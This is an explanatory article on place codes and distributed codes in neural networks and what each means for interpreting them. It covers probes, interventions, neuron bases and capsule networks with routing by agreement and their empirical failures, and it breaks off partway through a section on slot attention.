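# Place-coded and distributed representations in neural networks, and how each affects reading a network's internal structure

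## Two ways a network can represent what something is

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number at a time, called its activity. Each layer computes weighted sums of the activities in the layer before it and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights. A layer of 500 units produces a vector, or list, of 500 numbers for each input. In a plain stack of layers, that vector must contain any information about the input that later layers use.

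A network can represent an object's identity, meaning what kind of thing it is (an eye, a headlight, the letter C) rather than where it is or how big it is, in two ways. In a place code, the identity depends on which unit or group of units in the network is active. "Place" refers to a place in the network, not in the image. One unit represents eyes and another represents headlights, so an observer can tell them apart by checking which unit is active. In a value code, eyes and headlights use the same units, and the pattern of values across those units represents the identity. A value code of identity is more commonly called a distributed representation, which is also the older term.

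The terms of this contrast come from *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021), which describes an imaginary vision system called GLOM. Geoffrey Hinton wrote that if every group of units can represent any type of part, "identities are value-coded rather than place-coded". He wanted this because place-coding handles similar parts poorly. A car headlight and an eye, for example, look alike and sit in similar positions within a larger whole. If one reserved group of units represents both, its activity doesn't show whether the part belongs to a car or a face. If two separate groups represent them, the network can't use what they have in common. In a value code, their vectors can be partly alike, so the network can distinguish them and still use their similarities.

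Hinton also predicted that even where it is hard to work out what the individual neurons in such a system are doing, it should be trivial to find the image locations that hold nearly identical vectors, and so to see how the system has divided the image into objects and parts. Judging that prediction requires knowing what each code makes easy or hard to see, and an example with two units is enough to show most of this.

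### A cup and a bowl

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cups and bowls. A place code gives each kind its own unit, so a cup is (1, 0) and a bowl is (0, 1). A value code might represent a cup as (0.8, 0.6) and a bowl as (0.6, 0.8). Both units are then active for both kinds, so neither unit is specific to cups or bowls.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. All four vectors here have length 1, so the cosine is just that sum. It is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for the place code and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the value code. Identical patterns would score 1.

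That similarity helps the network generalize. Suppose another unit is learning to respond to things that can hold soup, but is trained only on cups. The simplest learning rule adds a small multiple of the current pattern to the unit's incoming weights. If one such step raises the response to a cup by 0.1, it raises the response to a bowl by 0.096 under the value code and leaves it unchanged under the place code. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the same point with apes in *Distributed Representations*. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, and a network in which the two apes have similar patterns does this without any extra mechanism. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes cancel the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, leaving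 the fact linked to whatever distinguishes chimpanzees.

The same similarity is a disadvantage when the two kinds need different treatment. Suppose the further unit must respond to things with handles, giving 1 for a cup and 0 for a bowl. With the place code, the weights (1, 0) produce this response. With the value code, the only solution is roughly (2.86, −2.14), two large weights of opposite sign, so small errors in the activities matter much more. The literature calls unwanted carry-over between patterns interference. Place codes can still allow some generalization. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a network with one unit per concept can let activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours, and that such a network is hard to separate cleanly from a distributed one. It still has one particular unit that identifies each concept, which helps anyone who wants to know what the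 parts of the network represent.

### Counting units

A place code needs a thousand units to represent a thousand kinds. With a value code, the number of units needed depends on how finely later layers can distinguish levels of activity, because two units with unlimited precision could represent any number of kinds as slightly different directions in a plane. Hinton and colleagues therefore counted using units that are either on or off.

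The difference between the two representations grows when each kind of thing is a combination of properties. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses examples by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which units represent coloured shapes. The numbers of units needed for four colours and four shapes, and for ten of each, are as follows.

| Code | Units for 4 × 4 | Units for 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
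| One unit for each coloured shape | 16 | 100 |
| One unit for each colour and one for each shape | 8 | 20 |
| A different on/off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | 7 |

Olah argued that the middle and bottom rows of the table are different strategies that compete for the same capacity, rather than points on a scale from less to more distributed. The middle row relies on composition. A red square activates the unit for red and the unit for square, so whatever the network learns about red carries over to every red thing. The bottom row packs unrelated items into few units, and a later unit that takes a weighted sum usually cannot pick out "red" from them. People often credit distributed representations with both easy generalization and compactness, which Olah attributes to these separate strategies. The cup and bowl patterns helped learning because they were similar. Arbitrary patterns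 over shared units would also have saved space, but they would have taught the network little about bowls.

A distributed code can represent continuously varying properties accurately with far fewer units. Hinton and colleagues analysed the case where each unit responds to any feature within a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions. With n units, the accuracy with which the whole set locates one feature is proportional to n × r^(k−1). An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius of every zone makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise. If each unit instead has its own separate zone, accuracy grows only as the sixth root of the number of units, so doubling it takes 64 times as many. The advantage of distributed coding holds as long as few features are present at once. When many are close together, several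 fall in every zone and the pattern of active units no longer separates them.

Place codes also make it awkward to add a new kind after the wiring is in place, because an unused unit must already have the right connections. Hinton and colleagues estimate that in a collection of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to a given set of six is one in a million. A value code can represent the new kind as a new pattern across existing units.

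### How many units, and whether they are reserved

The number of units that represent an object's identity is often confused with whether those units also represent anything else. Ten units that switch on together for cups and for nothing else are a place code, although no single unit represents the identity alone. Someone could remove three of them and still find cups represented in the same place by the other seven.

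A network can also reserve a group of units for a role and represent whatever fills that role as a distributed pattern across the group. To represent "chimpanzees like onions", Hinton and colleagues set aside one module of units for the agent and another for the object. Either module can hold the pattern for a chimpanzee, an onion, or anything else. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

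So one network can use different codes for different properties, and calling the whole network "distributed" leaves unclear how it represents any one of them. *Are capsules a good idea?* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of a convolutional network, an image model that applies the same feature detectors across the whole picture. The network represents what is present by which detector is active, and its position by where the activity occurs in that detector's map of the image, so both properties are place-coded. A network could instead represent position as two numbers, such as (−0.63, −0.43) from the centre of the image, and keep identity place-coded. In GLOM, position is place-coded because each location in the image has its own units, while identity is distributed across the vector those units hold.

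### Two objects at once

Codes in which different things share units can become ambiguous when several things are present at once. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). If both are in view and the network adds their patterns, it gets (1, 1, 1, 1). It gets the same sum for a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0). The sum records which colours and shapes are present but not which colour goes with which shape, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

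This ambiguity can arise even with a single property. In the value code, the patterns for a cup and a bowl add up to (1.4, 1.4), but so do two copies of the pattern (0.7, 0.7), which represents a vessel in between. In the place code, the cup and bowl patterns add up to (1, 1), which represents one cup and one bowl.

Hinton and colleagues, whose own example used the coordinates of two dots, noticed that part of the problem remains even with a single object in view. Suppose another unit should respond to red squares and blue circles but not to red circles or blue squares. It adds up the weights of the active units and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t. Responding to red squares and blue circles requires red + square and blue + circle each to be more than t, so the four weights together must exceed 2t. Not responding to red circles or blue squares requires red + circle and blue + square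 each to be at most t, so the same four weights together must be at most 2t. These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of weights produces the correct responses.

A network can avoid this problem by reserving a unit for every combination, which takes the number of units shown in the top row of the table. It can also give each entity its own group of units, as with the agent module. GLOM assigns units to image locations, on the assumption that at most one part occupies a location at each level of detail, so location determines which features belong together. A network can also combine a pattern for a role with a pattern for its filler in one shared vector, and tensor products are the classic example of this.

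### Reading structure, and the tools for it

Reading a network's structure means working out from its activity which entities it represents, what each one is, and how they are related, such as that this eye is part of that face, or that this word is the subject of that verb. Finding that a layer contains information about eyes is only part of this task.

One of the two main tools researchers use is the probe, a small model, often a single weighted sum, that they train to predict some property from a layer's activity. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the layer contains information about that property in a form the probe can extract, though the network may never use it.

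An intervention changes the network's activity, for instance by erasing one direction in it or replacing it with the activity from a different input. If the network's output then changes as a hypothesis predicts, this is evidence that it relies on what the researchers think they have found.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the two together. They trained a small network to give the compass relation between pairs of large US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others from their vectors with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When they removed the coordinate directions from the vectors, the network's accuracy fell from 97.94% to 22.43%. When they kept only those directions and removed everything else, accuracy was still 93.16%.

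The probe alone would have been weaker evidence than it looks. Olah points to the code with one unit for each coloured shape. A linear probe for "red" succeeds there by adding up the units for red circle, red square and so on, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

### Why a single unit may mean nothing

Another reason to be wary of examining units one by one is that what they do can change without affecting the network's output. Write h for a layer's activity and W for the weights that the next layer applies to it, so that the next layer receives W h. Take any invertible matrix R, and replace the activity with R h and the weights with W R⁻¹. The next layer receives W R⁻¹ R h, which equals W h, so the network's outputs stay the same even though every unit in the layer now does something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) applies this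 argument to word embeddings, the vectors in which language models store words, and concludes that there is no reason to expect the individual entries of such a vector to be meaningful.

Rotating the place code by about 37 degrees turns the cup into (0.8, 0.6) and the bowl into (−0.6, 0.8). Both units are now active for both kinds, so the code looks distributed, but the cosine is still 0 and the similarity that helped learning is absent. Olah dismisses this as a trivial sense of "distributed". If R is instead the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which is invertible, it turns the place code into the value code of the earlier example. This raises the cosine from 0 to 0.96 without changing what the network does. No test of present behaviour could therefore distinguish the two networks, although they would generalize differently if training continued.

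If two locations hold the same vector h before any such change, they both hold R h afterwards. A method that looks for matching whole vectors therefore does not depend on which coordinates the network uses, and this is a good part of why Hinton's prediction is plausible.

The argument depends on the step between the layers being linear, and in most layers it is not. A common choice is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, unit by unit. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A rotation therefore no longer cancels out, and the axes along which the function acts become special. From here on, "neuron" means a unit that applies its own non-linear function in this way. The directions of the individual neurons form the neuron basis. Elhage and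 colleagues call a basis that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis.

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how much freedom remains with several non-linear functions. With ReLU, one can still reorder the neurons and rescale each of them. With GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, one can only reorder them. Removing the non-linear function restores the full freedom.

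Because the neuron axes are special, training might line features up with them, but this is not guaranteed. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the non-linear function causes this alignment. He trained small networks to reproduce images, including handwritten digits, using non-linear functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes. In one example, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. He swept a cone through the space of activities and counted how many activity vectors fell inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the directions he had chosen, or directly opposite them, and not around the neuron axes. Before training, they did not cluster. The result shows that the alignment follows the function's directions, but not how strong the effect is in large models, because the networks were small and Bird had deliberately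 removed other possible influences, such as normalization and certain optimizers. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further, treating individual neurons as an artefact of the functions that designers choose and working with functions that have no preferred axes.

Features can also fail to line up with neurons even where the basis is privileged. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

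Even with the axes fixed, a network's behaviour does not determine the similarities between its activity vectors. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied how much the activity of non-linear networks with one hidden layer can vary while the input-output function stays exactly the same. They proved that the symmetries they consider act on the activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by the inverses of these operations. For example, an added neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes to every comparison between activity vectors but not to the output. A probe could still read a property off that neuron, and only an intervention would show that the output doesn't depend on it. Using these operations, they obtained networks that compute the same function but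 have nearly uncorrelated tables of pairwise similarities. The ambiguity grows with the number of spare neurons. It goes away under certain conditions, notably if one selects the solution with the smallest weights, in which case the similarities reflect how much each feature contributes to the function. Ordinary training often penalizes large weights, which favours this solution without guaranteeing it.

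### Where the terms come from

The extreme form of a place code has been a joke in neuroscience since about 1969, when Jerry Lettvin told his MIT students about a fictitious surgeon who removed every "mother cell" from a patient's brain to cure an obsession with his mother, then moved on to grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier, calling the cells gnostic neurons. The "grandmother cell" became the position nobody wanted to hold. In 2005 a group in California reported neurons in human patients that each fired for one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston, but they took this as evidence that few cells, rather than exactly one, respond to each person. Later work on macaques looks much more like a value code. About 200 face cells, each of which measures a face along one axis, are together enough to specify any face.

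The idea of distributed representation took hold in artificial networks in the 1980s. In 1985 Touretzky and Hinton described it as a scheme in which many units represent each symbol and each unit helps to represent many symbols. Neuroscientists had a related distinction between place codes and rate codes, two ways cells can signal a quantity. In a rate code, a cell's firing rate rises and falls with the quantity. In a place code, different cells respond most to different values, so which cells fire indicates the value. Sejnowski (1987), in *Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, described neurons of the sensory cortex as using a place code, with the firing rate giving the probability that a variable lies within some region, not the variable's value.

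Ballard (1986), in *Cortical connections and parallel processing*, proposed "value unit encoding", a scheme that gives parallel access to many different values of a few parameters. This proposal and Sejnowski's description, which draws on joint work with Ballard and Hinton, suggest that a value unit stands for one particular value or range of values. The active unit would then indicate the value, so Ballard's term describes something close to a place code, which is nearly the opposite of what Hinton meant by "value-coded" in 2021.

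Prieto and colleagues use "value-coding feature" in yet another sense, to mean a real number, such as a city's longitude, that a linear probe can read from a vector. They contrast it with a "presence-coding" feature, which records whether something is there. A value code of identity may contain both kinds of feature. Hippocampal "place cells", which fire when an animal is at a particular spot, are a separate subject.

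## Capsule networks: a reserved group of units for each kind of part

A capsule network is a deliberate attempt to build a readable place code. Its designer divides each layer into small groups of units, called capsules, and intends each capsule to represent one kind of thing, such as a nose or the digit 4. The active capsules indicate what is in the image, and the numbers inside each one describe the thing it represents. Hinton and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, and *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) presented the version that made it well known. Most later tests examine that network or close variants of it.

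### How the 2017 network works

The network classifies small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer of 256 feature detectors. The next layer contains the primary capsules, which are meant to represent parts of digits. It has 32 types of capsule, each repeated at the 36 positions of a 6 × 6 grid, for a total of 1,152 capsules of eight units each. The top layer has ten capsules of 16 units, one for each digit. The designers assigned the top capsules to the digits, but training determines what each type of primary capsule responds to.

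Each capsule outputs a vector. Its length represents the probability that the capsule's kind of thing is present, and its direction represents the thing's properties, including its pose (position, size and orientation). A probability can't exceed 1, so the network "squashes" each capsule's total input s into an output v:

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

Here ‖s‖ is the length of s. The formula keeps the direction of s but shrinks its length. For example, a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 10 becomes about 0.99.

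Between the two capsule layers, every primary capsule i has a separate matrix W_ij for each digit capsule j. Multiplying the primary capsule's output u_i by this matrix gives a prediction of the digit capsule's output, which the literature calls a vote:

vote_ij = W_ij u_i

A vote is a conditional prediction that if this stroke belongs to a 4, the 4 has this position, size and slant. The matrix is meant to capture the spatial relationship between part and whole, which stays the same when the viewpoint changes. If the stroke turns, the predicted 4 turns with it. The designers therefore expected capsules to cope with unfamiliar viewpoints.

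A digit capsule's total input is a weighted sum of the votes for it, s_j = Σ_i c_ij vote_ij, where the weights c_ij are called coupling coefficients. Each primary capsule's coefficients are positive and add up to 1 across the ten digits, so the capsule divides its output among the digits its part could belong to.

A procedure called routing by agreement works out these coefficients afresh for every image. Each pair of capsules has a score b_ij, which starts at zero, and the network repeats three steps, usually three times:

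1. Turn the scores into coefficients: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).
2. Compute each digit capsule's total input s_j and squash it to get v_j.
3. Add the agreement between vote and output to the score: b_ij ← b_ij + v_j · vote_ij.

The product in the last step is large when a vote points the same way as the combined output. A part therefore sends more of its output to a whole when other parts have made similar predictions about that whole.

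Suppose there are two parts, an eye and a mouth, and two possible wholes, a face and a car. Both parts' votes for the face are (1, 0). For the car, the eye's vote is (1, 0) and the mouth's is (−1, 0). In the first round every coefficient is 0.5. The weighted votes for the face add up to (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0), while the votes for the car cancel out. Each part's score for the face rises by 0.5, which raises its coefficient for the face to 0.62. By the third round that coefficient is 0.75 and the face capsule's length has grown to 0.69, while the car capsule's length is still zero.

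Training pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. It also uses a decoder, a small network that redraws the image from the 16 numbers in the correct capsule, with the other capsules set to zero. The decoder can redraw the image accurately only if those numbers describe how the digit was written.

### Where identity and position are held

Both capsule layers place-code identity, but only the primary layer place-codes position. There, a stroke's position depends mostly on which of the 36 grid positions is active. The top layer has no grid, so the digit's position has to be in the 16 numbers. Sabour and colleagues describe this as a shift from "place-coding" to "rate-coding". They expected the shift to happen gradually in deeper networks, with higher capsules needing more units because they have more to represent.

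The design also assumes that each location contains at most one thing of each type. This avoids the binding problem, since a capsule never has to hold the poses of two eyes at once. But a network whose top capsules cover the whole image can't represent two 4s at once, and Sabour and colleagues left such images out of their data. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) lists the assumption as a problem with earlier capsule models.

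### What the network could do

On MNIST, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of test images, compared with 0.39% for a conventional convolutional network with over four times as many weights. Routing helped only in combination with the decoder. Without the decoder, the error was 0.35% with three rounds of routing and 0.34% with one round, which leaves the coefficients at their equal starting values.

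Routing mattered more when digits overlapped. Sabour and colleagues overlaid pairs of different digits, with their bounding boxes overlapping by 80% on average. The error was 8.1% for a convolutional network, 7.5% for capsules with one round of routing and 5.2% for capsules with three rounds. The decoder could redraw the two digits separately, assigning some shared pixels to both.

The network was also more accurate on distorted digits. After training on digits that had only been shifted, it correctly classified 79% of the digits in AffNIST, a version of MNIST with small rotations, stretches and shears, compared with 66% for a convolutional network that did equally well on undistorted digits. Results on colour photographs were weaker. Seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which is about the same as the first convolutional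 networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, because capsules do better when they can account for everything in the image.

To find out what the 16 numbers inside a digit capsule represent, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton changed one at a time, in steps of 0.05, and had the decoder redraw the digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness, slant, or a local detail such as the size of the loop in a 6, and some controlled a mixture of properties.

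This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a probe would be. But the architecture gives the 16 numbers no privileged basis, because squashing preserves direction and routing uses only lengths and products of vectors. Training therefore happened to produce the readable numbers, and Sabour and colleagues showed examples without measuring how many are readable.

### The promise of a parse tree

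The larger aim was to make a scene's structure readable. Each image has a different parse tree, but a network can't create new units for each one. In slides for a talk on GLOM, Hinton said capsules solve this by permanently allocating a piece of neural hardware to every possible node and activating a few of these pieces for each image. Sabour and colleagues compared forming a tree this way to carving a sculpture from a rock.

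If the design works as intended, an observer can read the tree without a probe. Its nodes are the capsules with long vectors, and its links are the large coupling coefficients. To find the eyes and the mouth, the observer would start at the face capsule and look for the capsules that send it most of their output.

The 2017 results don't show that this happens. The network has only one layer of routing, so any tree in it has two levels. MNIST has no labels for parts, so nobody could check whether a given primary capsule represents a particular stroke. The coefficients for each capsule must add up to 1, but nothing forces one of them to be close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

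### Testing for the tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, ran the most thorough test. They trained 121 architectures, 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. They kept the 2017 routing procedure but changed the convolutional layers at the bottom and used a squashing function that is more sensitive near zero, which makes it easier to stack many layers.

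Mitterreiter and colleagues reasoned that if coupling coefficients are the links of a parse tree, they should change when the image changes. They took one capsule with n possible targets in the next layer, recorded its coefficients over many images, and computed the standard deviation of the coefficient for each target. They compared this with a perfect router, which sends everything to exactly one target on each image and uses all n targets equally often. With ten targets, such a router has a coefficient of 1 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. In general the value is √((1/n)(1 − 1/n)). The average ratio of the actual standard deviation to the perfect one is the capsule's routing rate, and n times this rate is what they call the expected number of target capsules.

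Their main example had four layers of 16 capsules below a layer of ten digit capsules. They trained it on digits ten times, each time until it classified 99.2% of undistorted digits correctly.

| Capsule layer | Capsules | Still alive after training | Active on an average image | Effective targets in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 1.72 |
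| 3 | 16 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.78 |
| 5 (digits) | 10 | 10.0 | 3.1 | – |

In the middle layers, the number of effective targets is below two, so where an active capsule sends its output depends little on the image. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute the more variable routing into the top layer to the training signal, which acts directly on the digit capsules.

The published figures match the routing rate multiplied by the number of living targets, so the measure isn't literally a count of targets. With seven living targets, a capsule that switched cleanly between two of them would score about 2.9, so a score of 1.72 means less switching than the phrase "fewer than two targets" suggests. The measure can't distinguish a capsule that always uses the same target from one that always spreads its output in the same way, but neither would give a different tree for a different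 image.

The links also varied little in a comparable network trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the scores in the middle layers were 1.37 and 1.61. This counts against the explanation that the links vary little because single digits don't have much structure to parse.

### Dead capsules and changing viewpoints

Like the links, the nodes of the supposed tree did not work as intended. In the main example, every primary capsule was active on every image. If these capsules represented parts, every image would contain every part, and a 1 would have the same parts as an 8.

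In higher layers, many capsules died during training, meaning their vectors shrank to almost nothing for all images and stayed that way. In the main example, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer died, and in one deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer did. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the cause to the way the network learns. The weights leaving a capsule are updated in proportion to its activity, and the training signal that reaches the capsule depends on the size of those weights. Once the activity and the weights are both close to zero, neither can recover. The top layer avoids this problem because the training objective acts on it directly.

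The network with 29 dead capsules classified 84% of AffNIST correctly with only three live capsules in that layer. Three capsules that are either on or off can form only eight patterns, too few for ten digits. Unless the dead capsules still carried a faint signal, the values inside the live ones must have helped to distinguish the digits. Training would then have replaced part of the designers' place code for digit identity with a value code.

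Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested whether capsules respond to the same part from different viewpoints. Rotating a digit should change the direction of a capsule's vector but not its length, because the part it represents is still present. They compared the lengths before and after rotating, shearing, scaling and shifting the images, using a correlation that equals 1 if nothing changes. The correlation fell steadily in every layer below the top one as the distortions grew. It also fell in the primary capsules of the original 2017 network.

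Finally, they trained networks with all coupling coefficients fixed at the same value, so no tree could form. On AffNIST, all 21 of the best architectures did better this way, and the top score rose from 88% to 92%. But on CIFAR-10, routing by agreement equalled or beat fixed coefficients in all 21 of the best architectures, and some deeper networks barely learned without it. So routing can help a network learn even when its coefficients don't form a readable tree.

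They concluded that no parse tree had emerged and that the network "is not a sufficient implementation of the capsule idea". They restricted the claim to the 2017 design but expected similar trouble in other models that compute their coefficients the same way. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) found a related problem with EM routing, a later procedure that groups votes into clusters. Capsules died in a ten-layer network that used it. In *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024), a network with six intermediate capsule layers reached an accuracy of about 76%. With seven, all the intermediate capsules died and accuracy dropped to 10%.

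### Too many trees, or too few

The links in deep capsule networks hardly change, but those in the shallow network of 2017 vary too much. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, trained that network on MNIST without its decoder and recorded the coefficients linking the primary capsules to the predicted digit. After rounding each coefficient to one of a few levels, they counted 8,147 different patterns across the 10,000 test images, so most images had a pattern, or "tree", of their own.

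The count overstates the variety, since changing one coefficient by one level counts as a new pattern. Even so, a useful parse tree should be the same for images with the same structure and differ when the structure differs. Two ordinary 4s should have the same tree, but here they usually didn't.

Renzulli and colleagues tried to reduce the number of trees by pruning, or removing weights that contribute little. In *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, Renzulli (2024) reports that pruning 86% of the weights left accuracy on MNIST unchanged at 99.56%, while the average entropy of the patterns for each digit fell from 9.5 bits to 4.2, roughly equivalent to going from 720 equally common patterns to 18. But when Renzulli trained the decoder along with the rest of the network, the entropy only fell from 9.9 bits to 9.4. The decoder made the numbers inside the capsules readable,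 so it seems hard, at least on MNIST, to get both readable properties and a small set of trees.

A small number of patterns doesn't prove that there is a tree. One compact capsule model had an entropy of only 0.25 bits on CIFAR-10, but Renzulli found that beyond the simplest datasets its coefficients had collapsed to similar values. The patterns varied little because the model was hardly selecting anything.

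### The same digit from different parts

All of these networks learn to classify, and classification may not require a network to find parts. Lewis Smith's 2020 model is informative because it had to build images out of parts explicitly. It was a generative model, meaning it described how an image comes about. It first selects which objects are present and gives each a pose A. Every object consists of parts, and a part whose pose within the object is M appears in the image with pose AM. Each lowest-level part is a small fixed picture, or template, which the model moves, turns and stretches before adding it to the image.

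Such a model should be able to represent a rotated 3 by changing A, which rotates all the parts of the 3 together. Smith coloured the templates to see where the model used each one. When a digit moved only slightly, the model used the same templates for the same strokes, but when the digit was rotated a long way, the model assembled it from different templates. The resulting picture was accurate, but the model had not represented the rotated digit as a rotated version of the upright one.

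The effect showed up in performance too. A classifier that used only the presence of the top-level objects was right 96% of the time on upright digits and 44% of the time with rotations of up to 180 degrees. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a rotated 6 looks like a 9. Some could also come from the encoder, which works out poses from pixels and hadn't been trained on rotated digits. Smith therefore added rotated digits to the training data, but performance still fell sharply as the range of rotations grew. So did the performance of the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder, a related model by other researchers.

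Smith's main explanation is a lack of identifiability, meaning that the data don't determine which of several internal descriptions is right, because many combinations of templates produce nearly the same picture. In principle, training should favor the description in which whole objects rotate, because it is more probable under his model. But the higher levels can only start learning once the templates reproduce images reasonably well. If the templates are already being used inconsistently by then, the higher levels have no regular arrangement of parts to learn.

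A template's label based on upright digits can therefore be wrong for rotated ones. An observer might correctly identify template 7 as the top curve of an upright 3, then find it used for a different stroke when the digit is rotated. This can happen even when the network reconstructs the digits well, so good reconstructions don't show that the label still applies.

Symmetry adds to the ambiguity. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its orientation isn't well defined, yet the model has to assign it one and use that to predict the whole. Hinton saw a similar difficulty in the EM-routing capsules, where a circle representing an eye has no particular orientation but must still be used to predict the full pose of the face.

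Smith also questioned whether there is always a correct set of parts to find. The Chinese character 明 ("bright") consists of the characters for sun and moon, which consist of strokes. Whether its parts are characters or strokes depends on whether one is learning vocabulary or calligraphy, and can't be determined from any collection of images. He was sceptical that a better-tuned model would succeed, but didn't rule it out.

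### Is the idea at fault, or the implementations?

A defender of capsules could reply that these experiments tested only particular networks. If no tree formed in those networks, the experiments can't show whether a network with a real tree would be useful. Levi and van der Wilk (2025) make this argument in *SynDaCaTE* and provide a dataset in which the true parts are known, which the earlier tests lacked. Its images contain lines that form characters and characters that form words, and the dataset records the type and pose of each one. Researchers can therefore test separately how well a model finds parts in an image and how well it combines known parts into wholes.

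The 2017 capsule network needed more training examples than a modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy when both were given only images. When Levi and van der Wilk replaced the images with the internal activity of a network they had trained to find parts, both models improved greatly and performed about equally well. The researchers concluded that the capsule network is mainly limited by how well it finds parts.

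This fits the other evidence well. Mitterreiter and colleagues found primary capsules that were active on every image, and Smith found that the choice of parts was ambiguous. Routing by agreement may never have received sensible parts as input.

But even with good information about parts, the capsule network did no better than a convolutional network, though it was designed to combine parts. The result therefore doesn't support routing. A Set Transformer uses attention to let every part exchange information with every other. In a test of recovering characters from their parts, a Set Transformer with two or more layers had less than a tenth of the error of the alternatives, which did not include the capsule network.

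The defence is reasonable up to a point, and *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* still treats part-whole hierarchies as a promising route to better generalization. But "capsule" has no formal definition, as Mitterreiter and colleagues point out, so a defender can always blame the implementation for a failure. An argument against the idea itself has to target something that every version with reserved capsules shares.

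### The eye and the headlight

Hinton argues in the GLOM paper that treating the possible parts as a list of separate types, as capsule models do, "forces a hard decision" about whether an eye and a car headlight are the same type of part. The 2017 equations show why neither answer is satisfactory.

A capsule shared by eyes and headlights has one matrix for predicting a face and another for predicting a car, and it makes both predictions whenever it is active, even when the image clearly shows an eye. Separate capsules for eyes and headlights have separate, unconnected matrices. A network that has learned from thousands of faces that eyes come in pairs, at the same height on either side of a line of symmetry, therefore has to learn the same arrangement from scratch for the headlights of cars.

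Capsule networks still reserved a capsule for each kind of part because the matrix that predicts a whole from a part depends on what the part is. A nose and an ear, for example, lie in different places on a face. If each kind of part has its own capsule, the network gets the right matrix automatically. If a pattern of values represents the part's identity instead, the network has to compute the transformation from that pattern, which takes something more complicated than a single matrix multiplication.

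Reserving capsules also scales poorly with the number of kinds. The routing layer of the 2017 network has about 1.5 million weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculated that the same design would need 44 billion for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes and larger images. *Modern GLOM* (2026) argues that routing N parts to M wholes requires N × M decisions, which is too much to expect from gradient descent, the usual training method. Sabour and colleagues had criticized older speech-recognition models for using one unit per state, which they called exponentially inefficient, but their own capsules avoided that inefficiency only for pose and not for identity.

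Hinton's argument doesn't explain everything that went wrong. It doesn't explain why capsules die, and sharing knowledge between parts such as eyes and headlights matters little for a network that recognizes only ten digits. But better training or better primary capsules wouldn't solve the problem he identified, because it comes from reserving capsules for kinds of parts. Hinton's alternative was universal capsules, identical groups of units that can each represent any kind of part. In GLOM, his own version of this, knowledge about the shape of a particular kind of object is no longer confined to a small group of neurons, which he acknowledged is a disadvantage compared with most capsule models.

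## Slot attention: interchangeable groups of units

With universal capsules, each object still gets its own group of units, but only the pattern of values within the group represents what the object is. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, Slot Attention, in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It is a component that can be added on top of an ordinary image network. They call the groups slots and liken them to "object files", psychology's term for the temporary records people are thought to keep of the objects in view.

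### How slots divide up an image

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location, with information about position added. Slot Attention then fills K slots as follows:

1. Draw K starting vectors at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the network has learned.
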